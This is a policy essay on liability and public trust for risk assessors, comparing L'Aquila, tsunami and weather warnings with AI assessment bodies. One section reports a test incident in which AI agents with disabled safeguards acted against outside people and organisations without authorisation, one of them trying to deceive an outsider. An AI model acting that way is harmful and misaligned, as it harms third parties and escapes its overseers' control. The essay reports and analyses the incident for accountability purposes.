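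The Los Angeles Times' *The Italian quake inquisition* (2011) argued, before the L'Aquila trial had produced a verdict, that "I really don't know" would become the only safe answer. In the 1980s, American meteorologists feared that the ruling on the buoy would force them to add disclaimers to their forecasts, as Kohn reported at the time. Both predictions came from people with an interest in the result, and the American one was never tested because the appeal court reversed the ruling within 18 months.

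There is better evidence that liability makes people withdraw. The day after the L'Aquila verdict, the Major Risks Commission's president, Luciano Maiani, resigned with two other members and a senior official of the Civil Protection Department. Claims Journal's *Italy Disaster Experts Quit Over Quake Trial* (2012) reports that they no longer felt able to do their jobs. The Friuli mayors went further and voted to stop the work. But resignations can also be protests, and these did not leave Italy without advisers for long. The commission the government renewed in 2023 had 64 members from leading universities and institutes, according to OGS's *Civil Protection* (2023).

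One episode suggests that officials became quicker to warn. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, the Civil Protection Department told mayors in the Garfagnana valley in Tuscany that more earthquakes were possible there. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors or in their cars, and no damaging earthquake came. Some Italians blamed the verdict for the warning, but the officials may equally have been thinking of the 309 people who had died in L'Aquila.

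No one seems to have compared large numbers of forecasts before and after a change in liability, as economists have done with medicine. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment but their families could sue over theirs. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of being sued does change professional behaviour, though the effect in this case was modest.

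American weather forecasting also suggests that liability is not the main cause of excessive warnings. Forecasters there have had strong legal protection for decades, yet most of their tornado warnings are false alarms. They warn often because failing to warn of a tornado can be disastrous and because radar cannot show exactly where one will touch down. A body that assesses AI risk would still have strong reasons to warn too much even if it had complete legal immunity, or to say too little if ministers or companies preferred that.

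### Legal protection for AI assessors

No court appears to have ruled on an AI assessor's liability for a bad assessment. In the United States, the discretionary function exception would probably protect most of CAISI's judgements from lawsuits, such as which models to test and how seriously to take a result. The polio vaccine case suggests that an injured person might be able to sue if CAISI adopted a binding test procedure and its staff skipped a step. Agencies could respond by keeping all their procedures voluntary, which would protect them in court but make their work less reliable.

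British courts rarely hold a public body liable for failing to protect people from a danger it did not create, unless it had specifically taken responsibility for them. AISI is not a separate legal entity, so anyone with a claim would sue the government. Its testers therefore face little personal legal risk from an honest mistake, though no statute guarantees this. A statutory guarantee would matter more if parliament gave the institute powers or a duty to publish, because people could then challenge more of its decisions.

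A public body that assesses AI risk could have liability rules similar to those of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks and investment firms. The authority is liable for damages only if it acts in bad faith or violates human rights, but people can complain to an independent commissioner. When the investment company London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, a review found that the authority had supervised it badly. Savers could not sue the authority for this, so the government created a compensation scheme for them. A scheme for AI assessments could be set up in advance, so that victims don't have to rely on public sympathy.

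Immunity for good faith would have protected De Bernardinis if he believed what he said about the tremors in L'Aquila, and the families would have had nobody to hold responsible. Parliament could deny immunity for official statements that a particular model is safe when the assessor's own tests do not support them. Reassurance from an AI body could do as much harm as it did in L'Aquila, because hospitals and power companies might drop their own precautions. Ministers should be subject to the same exclusion. Testers who hear a minister exaggerate their findings would also need an explicit right to correct the minister in public, since the Italian appeal court did not expect scientists to do that on their own initiative.

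Italy's approach of protecting anyone who follows the guidelines fits AI less well, because good practice goes out of date within months. A trial can also bring out facts that nobody would volunteer. The L'Aquila court, for example, obtained the recording of Bertolaso's call and the minutes of the meeting. Where immunity prevents a lawsuit, an independent inquiry needs the power to demand the same kind of evidence.

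### Companies harmed by a warning

Suppose an assessor announces that a new model can help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Customers cancel contracts, and the developer's shares fall by a tenth. A month later, other laboratories find that the assessor misread its test results. The developer might have lost billions of pounds.

An American developer would find it very hard to recover that money from the government. The law that allows people to sue federal agencies contains the discretionary function exception and also excludes claims for libel, misrepresentation and interference with contracts. In Britain, a developer suing for defamation would have to prove serious financial loss, and the government could defend an honest report on a matter of public interest. In the EU, officials have to be more careful. A Finnish safety inspector said on television that an Italian company's vehicle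 lifts could be dangerous, although his ministry had taken no action against them. In 2007 the EU's highest court ruled that Finland could be liable if viewers had reason to think he was speaking for the state.

Food scares show that compensation need not depend on blame. In May 2011, health officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as the source of an E. coli outbreak that was killing people across northern Germany. They had a plausible reason to warn, because they had found dangerous E. coli bacteria on the cucumbers. But it was a different strain, and investigators eventually traced the outbreak to sprouted seeds. By then shoppers had stopped buying Spanish vegetables. The EU paid growers across Europe more than €200 million, so taxpayers shared the cost of the mistake with farmers who had done nothing wrong.

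Governments would be less willing to compensate an AI company worth hundreds of billions, and with good reason. The assessor would at least have suspected the company's product of something it might really do, and having to pay could lead ministers to press the assessor to soften its warnings. A fast procedure for correcting errors would cost less than compensation. The assessor could show the company its factual findings two days before publication, or two hours in an emergency, and print the company's reply next to its own conclusions. If the company disputed a result, independent testers could repeat the test within a fixed period, and the assessor would have to publish any correction as prominently as the warning.

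Unlike AISI and CAISI, private evaluators have none of the government's legal protection. A developer could threaten a small nonprofit with a lawsuit that the nonprofit would probably win but could not afford to fight. If public bodies come to rely on such evaluators, they should extend their legal protection to work done for them in good faith, or at least pay for the evaluators' legal defence.

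### When the assessor's own tests do harm

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine test of AI agents' cyber skills, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of the runs agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions over four days, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case an agent tried to deceive someone outside the institute, who refused to comply. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

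AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had no system for monitoring them live, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It told the people affected, published its findings in early August, and planned an outside review by METR. It also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

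Experts disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but said live monitoring should have been in place from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." He thought clearer civil liability might help prevent such failures.

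The reasons for protecting forecasters apply poorly to this kind of accident. Aldrich excused the Weather Service partly because it had not created the storm, but AISI had started the agents itself. An American court might still, on similar facts, protect the decision to allow internet access as a policy choice between realism and safety. Leaving the agents unwatched seems closer to failing to keep the lighthouse lit, although the government's lawyers could call that a choice about how to spend a limited budget too.

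British law also distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held the police liable to an elderly woman whom officers had knocked over while arresting a drug dealer in the street. Someone injured because an AISI agent had disabled a hospital's computers could make a similar argument. People who had only lost money would find it much harder to win a claim. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads rapidly among cattle, escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey where a publicly funded research institute and a vaccine company both worked with it. The government compensated farmers for the animals it slaughtered, but in 2009 a High Court judge dismissed claims from other farmers whom restrictions had stopped from moving or selling healthy animals. Businesses that lost a week's trade after a runaway AI test might also have their claims dismissed.

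It is also unclear how much the developer would be to blame. Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, but AISI chose the task and ran them without safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. The Commons business committee wants better redress for people harmed by AI. If parliament makes developers liable for what their agents do, it will have to decide who pays when a public tester is operating the agent. Otherwise developers would have a good reason to refuse AISI the unrestricted versions it most needs to test.

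The simplest solution would be for the government to pay for any damage that AISI's tests cause to outsiders, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. British nuclear operators already compensate people for radiation damage on that basis. Outsiders never agreed to the tests and can't check how the institute ran them. The money should come from the Treasury, since taking it from the institute's budget would leave less for the monitoring that might prevent the next accident. Because the institute would then have less financial reason to be careful, an outside inspector could approve the riskiest tests beforehand and stop any that lacked live monitoring.

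The Italian defence of following good practice would have fitted AISI's case fairly well, since AISI reported that the settings it used were common in the field. The Senate's version of the law also requires good practice to suit the particular case, so AISI's admission that it had been slow to reconsider internet access would count against it. AISI has since decided to require staff to justify internet access each time, to restrict it more tightly, and to monitor tests as they run. Like GNS, it could also tell the outsiders most exposed to its work more than it tells the public, for example by giving large internet platforms a contact who can stop a test at any hour.

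AISI's frank report could have cost it money in court if the agents had done serious damage, because an injured company's lawyers would have quoted its admissions. The next assessor to have such an accident may admit less. American law partly solves this problem in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of crashes as evidence in damages suits, so its investigators can write freely about who made which mistake. Parliament could give AISI's incident reports the same protection, on condition that the institute publishes them promptly and keeps the original records. Victims could still sue, using those records and the testimony of the people who ran the test.

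## What keeps the public's trust?

Courts can punish a careless warning agency, but they can't make people believe its next warning. Some people distrust an agency because they think its forecasters don't know enough, and others because they think the forecasters want money, attention or a minister's approval. These doubts need different remedies, because better radar won't persuade someone who believes the weather service is lying, and honesty alone won't keep the public's trust if the service keeps missing storms.

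### What the surveys find

More Americans trust the National Weather Service than consider their forecasts very accurate. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a survey of 1,100 adults, 69 per cent rated the agency trustworthy and only 3 per cent untrustworthy. About a third of people who got their forecasts from television or an app called them "very accurate", and most of the rest chose "somewhat accurate". People seem to forgive errors by forecasters they consider honest.

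Two months later YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) put the Weather Service's parent, NOAA, third among 25 federal agencies, behind the national parks and NASA. About 45 per cent of people found it trustworthy and 11 per cent untrustworthy, compared with 60 and 2 per cent in December. The drop may be partly due to the questionnaire, because the December survey asked about NOAA after questions about the weather, while this one listed it alongside the FBI and the immigration police. NOAA's net score (trustworthy minus untrustworthy) hardly differed by party, at 40 points among Democrats and 33 among Republicans, whereas the Drug Enforcement Administration's was minus 12 and plus 43.

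About six in ten Americans have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about the environment (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026, *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*). Democrats' distrust of official information fell under President Biden and jumped when Trump returned, while Republicans' distrust did the opposite. Weather forecasters have probably avoided most of this distrust because anyone can check tomorrow's forecast and because a forecast of rain rarely helps one party over another, two advantages an AI assessor would lack.

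Geological agencies face more suspicion about their motives when a crisis drags on. Katharine Haynes and two colleagues studied Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean where a volcano began erupting in 1995. Islanders and officials highly trusted the expertise of the observatory's scientists, but some islanders doubted the scientists' integrity because the British government employed them.

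Few surveys separate the two kinds of trust as clearly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), readers of the BBC News website rated government statisticians, and their ratings for competence and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.80. A pollster who asks only whether an agency is "trustworthy" is probably measuring a mixture of the two.

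Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about AISI or CAISI by name, so the evidence on AI bodies is indirect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies all came ahead of the companies. Semafor reported from a 2026 poll that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found little faith in government policy either. A public assessor would therefore start with some goodwill because it is a scientific body, but also face some suspicion because it is part of the state.

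### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave out their doubts because they fear looking incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people to test whether this fear is justified. In one experiment, the first group read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw no range but read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

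The combined results in the table are differences between group averages, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Added to the bare figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

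The range hardly reduced trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it slightly. If you picked one person who had read that sentence and one who had seen only the figure, the first would trust the source less about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty. The pattern was the same for immigration figures, whatever people thought of immigration. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real story about unemployment, and adding a range did not reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians.

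Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The vague sentence lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and a range had no clear effect. In a second study, 2,309 British people read either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. Even a forecast range as wide as 371 to 1,081 deaths did not reduce trust in the forecasters. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier Covid study in which a range reduced general trust in scientists, and none of their own tests found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

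Forecasters can gain trust by stating their uncertainty. In 2012 Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. People who saw the probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and forecast errors reduced their trust less. Participants learned each night's outcome. After a mild night, a forecaster who gave a 30 per cent chance of frost still looks sensible, while one who simply forecast frost looks wrong. An AI assessor's most serious warnings will seldom have an outcome that people can check, so it shouldn't expect to gain much trust by being open about its uncertainty.

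Overconfidence is riskier when the facts are likely to change. In 2022 Eleonore Batteux and colleagues reported an experiment in which British adults read a confident or a cautious announcement about a new vaccine, followed by information that contradicted it. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident version. Where people already distrust the authorities, admitting uncertainty can look like an excuse for avoiding responsibility, but claims of absolute safety arouse even more distrust, according to research summarised in *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*.

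When AISI's directors told the prime minister that they were "highly uncertain", they used the kind of caveat that did worst in these experiments. They may have had no choice, but they could give ranges for what they do measure and explain in the same paragraph why they can't give one for the larger danger.

### The tsunami warnings of March 2011

Three minutes after the earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a major tsunami warning. It soon forecast heights of six metres for Miyagi prefecture and three for Iwate and Fukushima. Many coastal towns had sea walls higher than three metres, but in Ofunato, in Iwate, the water left marks as high as 16 metres.

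The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains the error. To meet its three-minute deadline, the agency estimated the earthquake's magnitude from seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above about magnitude 8, these waves hardly get stronger, because the extra energy goes into much slower waves. The agency calculated a magnitude of 7.9, but the true magnitude was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. Seismologists had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, so nobody had a reason to question the figure.

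A second method, which uses the slow waves, should have corrected the figure within 15 minutes, but the shaking had driven most of the instruments it needed in Japan off the scale. A buoy ten kilometres offshore then recorded a sudden rise in the sea. At 3.14 p.m. the agency raised its tsunami forecast to six metres for Iwate and Fukushima and more than ten for Miyagi, and at 3.30 p.m. it forecast more than ten metres for all three. Power cuts can stop people from receiving such updates. The agency had also announced the first small waves it measured, some only 20 centimetres high, which may have persuaded people they could stay at home.

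The agency set up a commission of experts, emergency organisations and journalists, and asked local governments and the public for suggestions. The commission kept the three-minute deadline but changed the content of the warnings. If the earthquake may be larger than the first calculation suggests, the agency now assumes the largest one expected in the area. In its first bulletin it then describes the tsunami's height as "Huge" or "High" rather than in metres, and can add that a tsunami like that of 2011 is coming. It gives figures after about 15 minutes, when better data arrive. While a major warning is in force, the agency describes waves of a metre or less only as "currently observing". The new system began in March 2013, along with 80 new seismometers that strong shaking will not overwhelm.

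Replacing numbers with words does not contradict the experiments, because "Huge" is a clear warning to assume the worst and leave, not a vague caveat. The original forecast of three metres was a precise figure with no range, and people compared it with the height of their sea wall. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* notes that the old system sorted waves into eight height categories, which was more precision than the first minute of shaking could support.

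The redesign seems to have worked, though the evidence is thin. When a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the same coast in November 2016, people left well before the much smaller waves arrived, according to Lies (2016). But many of them would have left under the old system too, because they remembered 2011. The agency did keep its authority after publicly listing its own mistakes, including the ones that may have delayed people's escape.

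### Reviews that justify a warning

Agencies usually hold reviews when something has gone badly wrong. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the US National Weather Service sent a team to interview survivors. Most had looked for confirmation of the danger instead of taking shelter at the first siren. The service then began testing warnings that described the likely damage in stronger language. Agencies rarely study false alarms this closely, so critics are often the only people who discuss them.

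In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, three academics in New Zealand, describe how Wellington declared an emergency in June 2026 because dangerous waves were forecast. Hundreds of people left their homes. A buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but there was little damage on shore, and people asked whether the authorities had overreacted. In April, a mayor in Hawke's Bay had refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency for a cyclone, and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations.

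Eaves and colleagues call this "institutional trust fatigue". They read the cry-wolf research as showing that people keep responding to warnings if they understand the reasons, so they think the greater danger is that warnings get drawn into a political quarrel about bureaucrats. They want agencies to justify each warning, review it publicly afterwards, and involve Māori tribes and community groups in setting the thresholds for action. California already requires public reports after emergencies, but Eaves and colleagues say these tend to focus on what the agency learned, and that accountability alone will not rebuild trust.

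Their proposal is plausible but untested. The mayor who thought the declarations were woke might have thought the same of the review. But residents who spent a night in a school hall deserve to know what the forecasters saw, and a review would tell them whether the waves were smaller than expected or merely arrived at low tide. AISI's report on its own testing accident shows that it can be this candid, and it could publish similar accounts of its warnings, including any that seem excessive a few months later.

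### Alarms that come from outside

Official agencies also have to decide how to respond to other people's predictions. In 1989 Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, began telling audiences that there was an even chance of a large earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. He based this on the pull of the sun and moon. The danger was plausible, because some of the largest earthquakes in American history had struck there in 1811 and 1812. Newspapers reported that Browning had predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989, and one seismologist at a local university took him seriously.

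Most seismologists ignored him for months, expecting the story to fade. Then a moderate earthquake shook Missouri in September 1990. In October the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which had approved the Parkfield prediction five years before, published a working group's report. The group checked his theory against past earthquakes and found that it did no better than chance. It also found that, in San Francisco a week before the 1989 earthquake, he had spoken of earthquakes and eruptions around the world but had not predicted one there. The council saw no reason to expect an earthquake on 3 December more than on any other day, though it agreed that the region should prepare for an eventual earthquake.

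The council's report was thorough, but it came too late to stop the alarm. Schools closed in several states, people bought earthquake insurance, and television crews waited in New Madrid for an earthquake that didn't come. The report would have been more useful in the spring, before schools had made plans.

The Japan Meteorological Agency faced a similar rumour in 2025. A comic book by Ryo Tatsuki, first published in 1999, had "great disaster in March 2011" on its cover. A new edition in 2021 described a dream of a much larger tsunami in July 2025. As the month approached, airlines cut flights from Hong Kong, and about a third fewer visitors came from there in June than a year earlier. Ryoichi Nomura, the agency's head, called the prediction a hoax and said that nobody could specify the date, place and size of a future earthquake. A swarm of more than a thousand earthquakes in Japan's southern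 islands then made the rumour seem more credible. The agency repeated its explanation and told people to prepare as usual, since a strong earthquake could strike Japan at any time.

No disaster came on 5 July, the date most of the rumours gave. On 30 July a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia sent waves of just over a metre to Japan, and some people online credited the comic with predicting it. The agency's position held up because it had rejected the method of prediction without promising that no earthquake would come that month. The officials at L'Aquila were also trying to calm people alarmed by an amateur, but they went further and told them there was no danger.

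Both agencies could respond to the alarm because their scientists knew more about earthquakes than the people raising it. People who raise alarms about AI often work at AI companies and know more about the newest models than any official.

### When companies and their staff give the warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, set off the argument of September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and a resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since many Americans had by then turned against AI data centres. He also cites the economist Timur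 Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

Coxon expected people to question his motives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He therefore could not profit by making the company's technology sound powerful, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers him sincere, but notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive newspaper story and suspects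 that Coxon asked campaigners to spread the post. Lambert is more concerned about judgement, because he thinks that people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, live among colleagues who share their fears and lose touch with how others see the technology.

Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but it can't show that a forecast is right. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon named no dangerous project, released no documents and proposed no law. A seismologist who resigned in protest could point to public seismograms, whereas any evidence Coxon had beyond his impressions belonged to his former employers. Forlini still values the warning because it may make it easier for others to speak.

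A listener can allow for motives without deciding whether anyone is lying. The figures here are invented. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were, but also 45 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring publicity. The developer's warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, and should raise your estimate to

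(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) = 18 per cent

If a public assessor would warn just as reliably about a dangerous model but only 9 per cent of the time about a safe one, its warning should raise the estimate to 53 per cent, even if the two publish identical words. When several employees of one company repeat a warning, they add less than the same number of independent people would, since they have probably seen the same evidence and discussed it.

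A public assessor can give people a reason to believe a warning from a company they distrust. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company was starting a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics accused it of exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier ones, with significant improvement on attacks that take many steps. People who distrusted Anthropic now had a reason to believe the part of its claim that AISI had tested, even if they still doubted the company's motives.

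Rival companies have the strongest reasons to be suspicious of each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a mathematical study from 2026, describes two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. In the model, both wait too long because whoever acts first may lose the race. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming results makes matters worse, since its rival learns to distrust everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

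*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) finds that even a warning everyone believes can backfire. A laboratory that proves its AI model has a dangerous ability also reveals how advanced its research is, and a competitor may speed up to catch up. In the paper's model, paying laboratories to report dangers produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to set off a race. Sending some warnings through a narrower, confidential channel can greatly reduce that effect. The paper doesn't conclude that laboratories should keep quiet. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, it will warn only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger of a faster race.

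Neither model has been tested on real companies, but both suggest a use for a public assessor. If the assessor had tested both laboratories' AI models, neither laboratory would have to take the other's word. The assessor could also tell defenders about a weakness without saying whose AI model had found it, though this would work poorly when only one company could have built such a model.

### One official voice or several

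A single official voice helps in an emergency, because people on a beach don't benefit from hearing two seismologists disagree about the height of a tsunami. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* lists consistency among the features of an effective warning. Disagreement can also damage trust. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that disagreement among experts often had bad effects on audiences, whereas error ranges and probabilities had neutral or good ones.

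But agencies can lose more trust if people find out that they hid a disagreement or the reason for their advice. In February 2020, American health officials told the public not to buy face masks, saying masks would not protect them. In April they recommended covering the face. The evidence had changed somewhat, but officials had also wanted to save scarce masks for hospital staff. Many people concluded that the original advice had been a convenient lie, and began to doubt the officials' motives as well as their knowledge.

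An AI assessor would find it hard to hide disagreement anyway. Coxon accused senior people in the industry of sounding calm in public and frightened in private, and the sceptics have large audiences. If an official body claimed that experts agreed about extinction, the public could easily find out that they don't. An assessor also usually has days or months to explain itself, while a tsunami forecaster may have three minutes. The case for a single message is much stronger for test results and urgent precautions, where contradictory instructions could leave a hospital unsure whether to disconnect a system.

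The Bank of England announces a single interest rate and publishes how each of the nine people who set it voted. Disclosing their disagreements doesn't create confusion about the rate. AISI could likewise declare one alert level and say how many of its senior scientists wanted a higher or lower one. But naming those scientists would show companies and ministers whom to pressure.
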